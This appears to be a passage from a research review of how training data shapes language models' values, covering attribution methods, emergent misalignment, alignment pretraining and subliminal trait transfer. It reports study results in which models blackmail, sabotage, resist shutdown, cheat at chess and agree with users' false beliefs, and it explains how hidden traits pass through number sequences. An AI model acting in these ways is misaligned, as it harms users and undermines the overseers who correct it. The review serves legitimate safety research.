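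The team also used OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5 percent of conversations that the vector filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. In a separate speed test, the filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took almost 20 minutes. These results support using the filter in practice, but they are only modest evidence about character, because a change of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale concerns rare behavior.

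Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends the idea to preference training, after which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The company's researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new and old responses, then ranked preference pairs by how similar the difference between their accepted and rejected responses was to this average. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and repeating the training reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent, more than the researchers achieved with a gradient-based method or by having a language model judge the pairs.

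The model complied when the harmful request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, and refused without that instruction. Many of the top-ranked pairs also combined a harmful request with detailed instructions on tone and format. An internal direction identified the right training data, but the model had partly learned to respond to how people phrase their requests.

### When a feature follows phrasing

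The label on an internal direction can also be wrong. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) traced refusals in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 75 features from a sparse autoencoder. They fitted a weighted sum of the features to predict how likely the model was to begin its reply with "I can't". Then they took one training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how the weights would change.

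Training the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog increased the weights of features for violent scenes and for stereotypes about ethnic and religious groups. A single demonstration can therefore affect how a model treats subjects that don't appear in it.

Habibi and colleagues chose features that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or the reverse. They warn that such a feature could track imperative phrasing, a procedural structure or a formal register that happens to be more common in one group. In one of their models, two of the ten features with the largest weights have labels that describe a template or a short command. The team checked the features on several sets of prompts, but the sets came from the same collection, so the check could miss a habit of phrasing found throughout it. The weighted sum of the features predicted refusals with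 only 64 to 70 percent accuracy, so it leaves out much of what determines a refusal.

A persona vector has the same weakness. If a researcher builds a "caring" direction by contrasting warm replies with curt ones, the direction may represent a warm tone. Tracing it to its training data would then lead to documents with a warm tone, and the result would look like evidence for a concept of welfare.

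### Whether one trait lies behind the varied answers

The transfer between question types is the best evidence in these studies for a shared trait. A learned stock response to career questions would not explain why the model gives bad answers about politics and household accidents, or why the same training examples lead to both kinds of answer.

Experiments on activations support the same conclusion. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four models on bad advice, used sparse autoencoders to find the features that changed, and then strengthened single features in models trained only on good advice. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, strengthening one feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after the worst fine-tuning. Random features almost never had this effect. Several features caused misalignment, but they didn't all produce the same character. On one prompt,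 strengthening each of three features in a smaller Gemma model produced a different result: delusions of grandeur, rigid views on gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

However, the trait that bad answers share could be a manner, such as dismissive confidence, rather than a value. Contrasting good answers with bad ones wouldn't remove that manner. The correlation between influence and overconfidence fits this possibility, as does another result from Vetter and colleagues. In a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, they strengthened a feature labeled as polite markers of uncertainty, which is close to a style of speech, and misaligned answers fell from 27.5 to 1.25 percent.

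Insecure code is a useful test of the manner explanation because code has no conversational tone. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The table shows how often a random insecure example matched those answers better than a random secure one, where chance is 50 percent.

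| Model that supplied the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it | After it, using the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 43.1% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% | 60.4% | 24.7% |

In Mistral, the insecure code and the harmful answers clearly affect the model in similar ways, and shared wording is an unlikely reason because the secure examples closely resemble the insecure ones. The link in Qwen is weak, and it reversed when the researchers used Mistral's answers. To save computation, they used only the last four blocks of each network, so they could have missed links in the middle layers, where Grosse and colleagues found the most thematic influence.

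The connection was weak or absent before fine-tuning. The training either created it or strengthened a connection too faint for the method to detect. Someone who examined only the original model would therefore have had little warning that training on insecure code would change its character.

Together, these results make it more likely that at least some models learn a shared trait rather than a collection of separate habits. That trait could be a concept of harm, a character type, or a way of talking.

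### From bad traits to caring ones

Good and bad traits seem to be connected inside these models. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on bad advice, features for empathetic language and crisis response weakened, while those for manipulation and sarcasm strengthened. If a few thousand bad examples can shift a whole group of traits, good examples might shift it in the opposite direction. Training on one good value and measuring the others would test this more directly.

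Vetter and colleagues also searched for the origins of bad character, and their results complicate the idea that models learn care from stories. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these texts, lightly edited and each paired with a matching question, made at most 4.6 percent of answers misaligned, and in that case 32 percent were incoherent. When the team had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4 percent in Gemma 3 and most answers stayed coherent. New pairs based on random documents led to 4.0 percent misalignment.

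The content therefore mattered, but it had little effect on the assistant unless it was written as an assistant's reply or in the style of machine-written text. The experiment doesn't show which of the two was necessary. If care works the same way, the story about the widower and his neighbor could help a model represent kindness during pretraining without making the assistant any kinder. A few demonstrations might then attach that existing character to the assistant, which is close to what Marks and colleagues propose.

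Attribution may also work less well for caring behavior, because demonstrations of it largely repeat what the rest of the model's training already covers. Bad advice conflicts with almost all of that training, so the model can learn something new from each example.

The closest test on a caring phrase is in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which describes an attempt to remove ordinary assistant behaviors from an Olmo model, including its habit of telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 percent of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so the source of the phrase should have been easy to find. The researchers ranked the documents with several methods, including EK-FAC, internal directions and a language model judge. Removing the top 10 percent did not reduce the model's use of the phrase.

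The same methods worked on a mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, so a fault in the methods is not the obvious explanation. Training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems, also brought back most general assistant behaviors. The model may have been ready to speak this way before it saw the demonstrations, in which case no small set of them is responsible for the phrase.

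## Training on one value and measuring the others

Besides deleting documents, researchers can find out what a model's values depend on by training it on documents or examples that express a single value and measuring which other values change. Influence scores relate one document to one answer at a time, while these experiments measure how thousands of new examples affect a wide range of behavior. If the model learned only phrases from the examples, they should have little effect in situations where those phrases don't fit.

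### How far one value spreads

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. One is that the assistant should be kind to users who rely on it too much, but also steer them toward other people and other kinds of help. This is close to OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers AIs to people. Other values concern honest criticism of creative work, useful medical advice, political neutrality and consideration for third parties.

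The team trained models on one value at a time, in two ways. For preference training, a language model searched six public datasets for pairs of responses in which one clearly supported a given value better than the other. Forty-nine values had enough data, and the team used 4,000 pairs for each. For supervised fine-tuning, a language model was instructed to put a given value above everything else and wrote 5,000 demonstrations per value. The team used both methods on four base models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families.

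They tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions. In one, a gardener with a frost warning wants a plain yes or no about pruning roses, and one possible reply confidently says there is no need to ask local experts. Another language model judged how well each reply supported each value. A model's score for a value, from 0 to 1, is the average of these judgments over all scenarios involving that value.

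Write a for the score on some value before training and a′ for the score after training on a different value. The generalization score is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell

Suppose the team trains a model on honest criticism and measures its consideration for third parties. The team expresses any change in that consideration as a share of the largest change possible in the same direction.

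| Before | After | Calculation | Generalization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10/0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15/0.60 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02/0.05 | 0.40 |

The last row has the highest score but the smallest change, because the model had little room to improve. When Liu and colleagues used the plain difference instead of the score, the ranking of results for one of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original.

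Training on a value closed an average of 26 to 42 percent of the remaining gap on that value, depending on the model and method. It also shifted other values. In the smaller Qwen model after preference training, the trained value scored 0.33 on average, and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The largest fall was −0.79, which means that training on one value removed most of the model's support for another.

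The pattern was much the same across models. The rank correlation between the generalization scores of two models with the same kind of training was between 0.87 and 0.94. Paulo and colleagues found far less agreement when they compared which pieces of bad advice most affected different models. The same values may go together in different models even if each model learns them from different examples. But averaging over thousands of examples also removes a lot of noise, which could explain some of the higher agreement.

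Agreement was lower, between 0.58 and 0.69, when one model had trained on preference pairs and the other on demonstrations. If training only strengthened a single concept for each value, the source of the examples shouldn't matter so much. This weakly suggests that the spread depends partly on how the examples express the value, but the two methods differ in more than their data.

Some of the spread may also come from direct training on the other values. Many preference pairs were relevant to several values, but the team assigned each pair to only one. A pair assigned to honest criticism could also show a model resisting social pressure. Training on it would then strengthen both values without any generalization from one to the other.

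### What predicts the spread

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. They represented each value in several ways and checked whether values with similar representations had larger effects on each other. The best methods used the model's internal activations while it applied a value in context, as persona vectors do. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured generalization scores, compared with 0.05 for predictions made by comparing written descriptions of the values.

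Even a perfect measure of similarity would have reached a correlation of only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the spread from one value to another can depend on which one is trained. Training on honesty might raise bluntness by 0.3 while training on bluntness raises honesty by 0.1, and no single similarity score can match both numbers. A correlation of 0.45 is useful to a developer, but it leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

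These results do not show that concepts matter more than wording. The surface-matching account concerns the wording of the responses in the training data. The descriptions were not in that data, so a model that learned only surface patterns would not be expected to follow them. The team also compared the descriptions using sentence embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning as well as vocabulary, so the values' stated meanings failed to predict the spread.

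The same embedding software did much better when the team gave it example responses instead of descriptions. But responses that support a value also have a typical length, layout and tone, any of which could explain the improvement. Activations can also follow phrasing, as Habibi and colleagues warned in their work on refusals. The figure for descriptions may be low partly because the team had removed near-duplicate values by hand, which left few pairs of very similar descriptions.

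A safer conclusion is that a value's definition poorly predicts what training on it will do. Two values with similar definitions can have different effects, and training on one value can also raise another that seems unrelated. To separate meaning from style, researchers would have to write each value's training responses in several styles and check whether the effects on other values depended on the value trained or the style used.

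In one check, Liu and colleagues calculated gradients from the actual preference pairs used in training, which should have been the best information available. The predictions were much worse than with generic examples written to support or oppose each value. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generic examples contrast the two sides more sharply. The grammar studies and the work on bad advice also relied on such contrasts. An attribution ranking based on ordinary training examples may miss a value because those examples lack that contrast.

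The team also trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that went against those values and had the user ask to hear more. Models were more likely to return to their values when the values in their set had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions made no significant difference. Similarity in activations therefore seems related to how firmly a model holds a set of values, though nobody knows how much of that similarity reflects meaning.

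### Warmer wording and agreement with false beliefs

Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate and more sycophantic, which shows that values can be connected in ways their definitions don't suggest. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer. The new replies had more empathy, informality and validating language but were supposed to keep the same content. The dataset had 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The team fine-tuned five models on it, including GPT-4o.

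On questions with checkable answers, the warmer models' error rates were an average of 7.43 percentage points higher. On a test of whether models promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation, the error rate rose by 5.4 points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. In an illustration from the paper, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

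Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain this. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from their writing connects the two. If so, the training mainly changed the style of the replies, and a habit of agreeing came with it. Neither account of a caring answer fully explains this result. The model learned more than phrases, since its answers to factual questions changed, but it generalized from a manner of speaking and gave less truthful help to people who were sad. A simpler possible explanation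 is that the rewritten replies taught agreement fairly directly, because the team counted validating language as part of warmth.

Other values have similar side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on preference data selected for particular values. Training on one value also strengthened related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the values made them more validating and sycophantic. Because this happened with every value, the cause may be something the datasets share, such as a friendly conversational tone, rather than the values themselves.

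### From animals to people

Compassion for animals is a convenient value to add because developers rarely train for it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents were written in the style of institutional reports and presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

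The test had 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with unfamiliar species. A language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives.

| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
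| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the remaining difference was not significant. The model trained on questions and answers improved with the unrelated data, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

The first row is also an unfair comparison of formats. The document model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. The other model's count is so low because it learned only from the short answers, not from the questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount.

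The result also doesn't count clearly against surface matching. The researchers deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" across documents on different subjects, hoping to build a strong association that applied everywhere. A model that had learned to bring up welfare in those words, whatever the question, would do well on several of the grading points. The score also depended on which model wrote the documents, more than it should if only content mattered. With the same template, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 percent, and those by Grok-4-Fast to 37.3 percent.

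The better evidence for a general concept comes from testing compassion toward people, because a phrase about animal welfare wouldn't fit most questions about them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density, made in the same way. The animal model showed more compassion toward humans, both before further instruction training (p = 0.007) and after it (p = 0.009), though the animal documents never mentioned humans. But the test had only 15 questions, some about other subjects, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

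### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential training passage for a model's refusal to be shut down was about the fictional computer Hal. If stories like this shape an assistant's behavior, removing them from the pretraining data or adding better ones should change it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each.

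One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most writing about AI removed, including fiction about hostile machines. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing a high-stakes choice, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written in formats such as news articles, research papers and stories, and explained why the AI had rejected the other option.

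Each test question describes a situation and offers the model a good action and a bad one that would help it gain resources, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal. The team wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions and held back another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions behind the documents | Bad choices, held-out questions |
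|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had a very large effect, and it was just as strong on the held-out questions, so it didn't depend on training on the same scenarios. But both sets of questions came from the same question-writing model and had the same format, with one option that serves the AI's own interests and one that doesn't. A model could do well on all of them by recognizing that contrast.

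Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs were both close to having no preference. The good documents may have given the model a preference rather than corrected a bad one.

Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained only on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress a behavior more easily when the model has already learned it well. They trained only one model per condition because each run was expensive. Training on the documents about well-behaved AIs did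 not protect against emergent misalignment.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model and got a weaker result. Between pretraining and reasoning training, it trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first experiment. On seven tests in ordinary chat, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than models trained on neither, and the two kinds usually gave similar results. The documents about badly behaved AIs gave the better result on one of these tests, which measured sustained concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a significant difference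 on average.

OpenAI hypothesizes that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, so that it learned good behavior faster in later training. If so, a document's topic matters more than its attitude. The chatbot script in the shutdown query's list also matched the answer in topic but not in attitude. That could have been a weakness of influence scores, but here actual training produced something similar.

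Practice seems to generalize better than training on text about other AIs. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave a model realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial traits. Its behavior improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects it hadn't practiced, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Both this experiment and the earlier one were done at OpenAI, but they differed in too many ways to attribute the better result to practice alone.

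### Near-copies of the test and explanations of why

Surface matching predicts that training data will help most when it closely resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the opposite result. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and the model did so 22 percent of the time.

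The team first fine-tuned the assistant on about 10,000 similar situations in which it resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated the assistant's replies to the same sort of situation under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to avoid deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these replies, the assistant took the same good actions but put more effort into explaining the ethics. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and with roughly 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1 percent.

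The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. In it, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so it has no temptation to resist. Training on 3 million tokens of this data gave the same result as the 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. The quality of the advice was essential. When the team skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 percent.

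Matching on situations does not easily explain this, because both the 15 percent and the 3 percent came from training on situations like those in the test. The successful data differed in how the assistant explained itself. Still, the explanations share a distinctive vocabulary, such as "integrity" and "transparently", and a model that learned to write such sentences might be led to the right action by writing them. In a reply that Kutasov and colleagues print, the trained model works through its options and calls blackmail "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles". Training on the same vocabulary with weaker reasoning would show whether the words alone were enough.

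The team also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AIs, then on general conversations, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories described an AI getting through an ordinary but difficult conversation, with narration of how it set boundaries or stayed calm, and the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning. Vetter and colleagues had much less success with web documents about villains, possibly because those texts had no connection to an AI or an assistant.

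### Attaching the value to the assistant

Several of these studies found that a model can learn about a value without applying it as an assistant. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution documents, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A general concept of harm shouldn't depend on a feature as superficial as a name.

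Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model showed more compassion toward animals when the training documents attributed that compassion to AI assistants than when they only recommended it. The documents made the association from the assistant to compassion because Brazilek and Tidmarsh expected the model not to learn the reverse.

The most thorough attempt to make this connection is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The team inserted short comments into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read and refers to a written constitution. The comments made up only about half a percent of the training text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

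Minder and colleagues compared models that saw the comments throughout pretraining with one that saw them only near the end. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, early comments lowered the rate of risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones. In smaller models with less training, the difference was only about 4 points. Early comments also led the model to prioritize truthfulness and justice, while the other models put learning and creativity first.

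Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered much less. After post-training, their model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time when the documents were added in the last 1 percent of base-model training, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout. The studies used different material, and Minder's larger gap appeared only in the larger model, so it is unclear which result would hold for an assistant of current size.

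The gain on moral dilemmas appeared when post-training used replies written in the same persona and mostly disappeared when the replies came from ordinary public datasets. Changing only the marker that introduces the assistant's turn made little difference. The same-persona replies matched in both values and style, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the gain depended on.

To test whether anything passed directly from pretraining to the assistant, the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model with early comments still cited the missing article at an average of 21 percent of the usual rate across five articles, while a model without the comments never cited it. Citing an article is closer to recalling a fact than to holding a value, but the result is good evidence that an assistant's reply can draw on pretraining text that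 no post-training example repeats.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the earlier text can also change what a model learns from the later examples. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behavior, then fine-tuned them on identical data, and the models adopted different values. Searching the fine-tuning examples alone therefore could not explain the difference.

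## Training data that changes values without a visible connection

Looking for shared words or themes makes sense only if a reader can recognize how a training document is connected to the behavior it encourages. Since 2025, researchers have changed models' preferences and behavior by training them on data where readers see no such connection, including lists of numbers.

### A preference passed on through numbers

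In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's traits from text unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

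The original team got similar results with code and mathematical reasoning. Numbers from a broadly misaligned teacher also made students misaligned, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated in a chess game it couldn't win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers cheated no more than the original model.

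Gisler and colleagues ran a stricter test with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work, and another language model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, but for those two it was nearly the same whether the sentences insulted the animal or were unrelated to it.

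### Why numbers can carry a trait

The theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters. Call these θ₀, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its parameters. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step that reduces half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's parameters by

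η · JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this change with Δ is η · ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. If the trait affects the teacher's numbers at all, copying them moves the student partly in the direction the teacher moved.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and a higher x means a stronger preference for owls. The teacher's training moved it by (3, 1), and the model's output on a number prompt is x + 2y, so the teacher's output is 5 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 · 5 · (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). Its preference for owls grows, although it was trained only to match a number. In a model whose output is −x + 2y, the same gap of 5 would move the parameters by (−0.5, 1), and the student's preference for owls would shrink.

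*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only the student's first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the later steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student trained on images of random noise to copy three of the teacher's outputs that had no assigned meaning. It reached 55 percent accuracy on real digits, where chance is about 10 percent.

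The gradient for copying those outputs was almost perpendicular to the gradient for recognizing digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But on 78 percent of steps, it pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that small component, accuracy fell to 10 percent while the copying continued as before. Many small updates had added up to a large change. In language models, demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). If each example contributes so little, its influence score may be hard to distinguish from noise.

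Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that, in two language models, the student mostly learned a single internal direction, close to the one that the instruction had produced in the teacher. A preference for an animal generally didn't transfer if applying that animal's direction by hand couldn't change the model's stated preference. Training on the numbers seems to strengthen a preference that the model can already represent. A trait can therefore be general in the model even when the data that strengthened it have no theme, although the debate about values tends to treat these two issues as one.

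A single direction may not explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues found that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The best single direction they could find raised accuracy only to 48.8 percent.

### Whether teacher and student must share a starting model

In the original experiments, the love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. According to Blank and colleagues, such transfers fail because a direction's side effects on numbers differ between models. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that a shared starting point was strictly necessary for transfer in digit classifiers.

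Later results on language models weaken the condition but don't remove it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

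| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row includes 5,010 students, and chance would rarely produce more than about 586. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and architectures, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but the typical effect without one is tiny. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

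Teacher-student pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities. But that set includes probabilities for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals. Excluding the names sharply reduced transfer in a related experiment, so part of the signal came fairly directly from their probabilities.

The researchers also tested what in the numbers carries the preference. They replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Earlier work on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. In some models, then, the signal is partly the frequency of each number, a surface statistic that doesn't resemble an answer about animals.

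The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. At one setting, the student named wolves 50 percent of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, which only gave the model's name and said it was helpful. Without that prompt, it named wolves 13 percent of the time. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a small added set, though Tang and colleagues did find transfer in Pythia when training all the parameters.

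### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied data that would look normal in an assistant's training set, unlike lists of numbers. Their collection has 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses. Training a small Qwen model on any one of them makes it more likely to show one of eight behaviors, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. In one dataset, the assistant answers everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, but after training on it, the model responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

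The team asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviors each one causes. Twenty-one participants passed an attention check and made 168 predictions. Many datasets cause several of the behaviors, and any of them counted as correct, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time and a frontier language model 86 percent. When only the behavior that the dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers were right 21 percent of the time and the model 57 percent, while guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

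The gap between people and the model is less impressive than it looks. About 67 percent of the datasets in the test made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting this would probably have scored slightly better than the researchers did. When the frontier model missed the intended behavior, it usually predicted more resistance, which accounted for most of its correct predictions in those cases. Ye and colleagues had also searched for datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so the researchers' score doesn't measure how well experts would do with typical training data.

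A behavior can also increase without the model acquiring a new value. The team suspects that many of the datasets only made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

Unlike most preferences passed on through numbers, these effects often carry over to other models. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72 percent increased the intended behavior in all five other Qwen and Llama models tested. The figure was 84 percent for datasets whose effect language models had predicted correctly and 53 percent for those whose effect none had predicted. Different models therefore respond in similar ways to something in the text, even when neither people nor language models can identify it.

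### What readers miss or invent

If an influence ranking correctly identified the examples behind one of these behaviors, a reader would see sensible answers to everyday questions and might conclude that the method had failed.

The reader might also find a theme that isn't there. Gisler and colleagues looked for telltale words in the paraphrases by the teacher that loved dolphins and noticed "wave", which appeared five times there and once in the neutral teacher's paraphrases. The word came from accurate paraphrases, such as one that explained frequency in terms of a sound wave, and four extra uses in 10,000 examples are too few to suggest an ocean theme, however satisfying that explanation would be. Crowdworkers in the 2023 study made some similarly doubtful connections in ordinary training text.

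The main cause of a change in values can be the model that wrote or graded the training examples, which even a careful reading of the examples may miss. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) kept a misaligned teacher fixed and changed only the harmless data it used to supervise the student. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks showed it most.

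### Whether attribution can find what readers cannot

Influence scores don't depend on a document's meaning, so in principle they could find this kind of data. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number sequences, three language models and three animals per model. They used EK-FAC and two versions of gradient similarity to rank the training data by how much it influenced the model to name the animal. Then they trained new students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths and compared them. A difference of 1 means the two students were as far apart as the original model and one trained on all the data.

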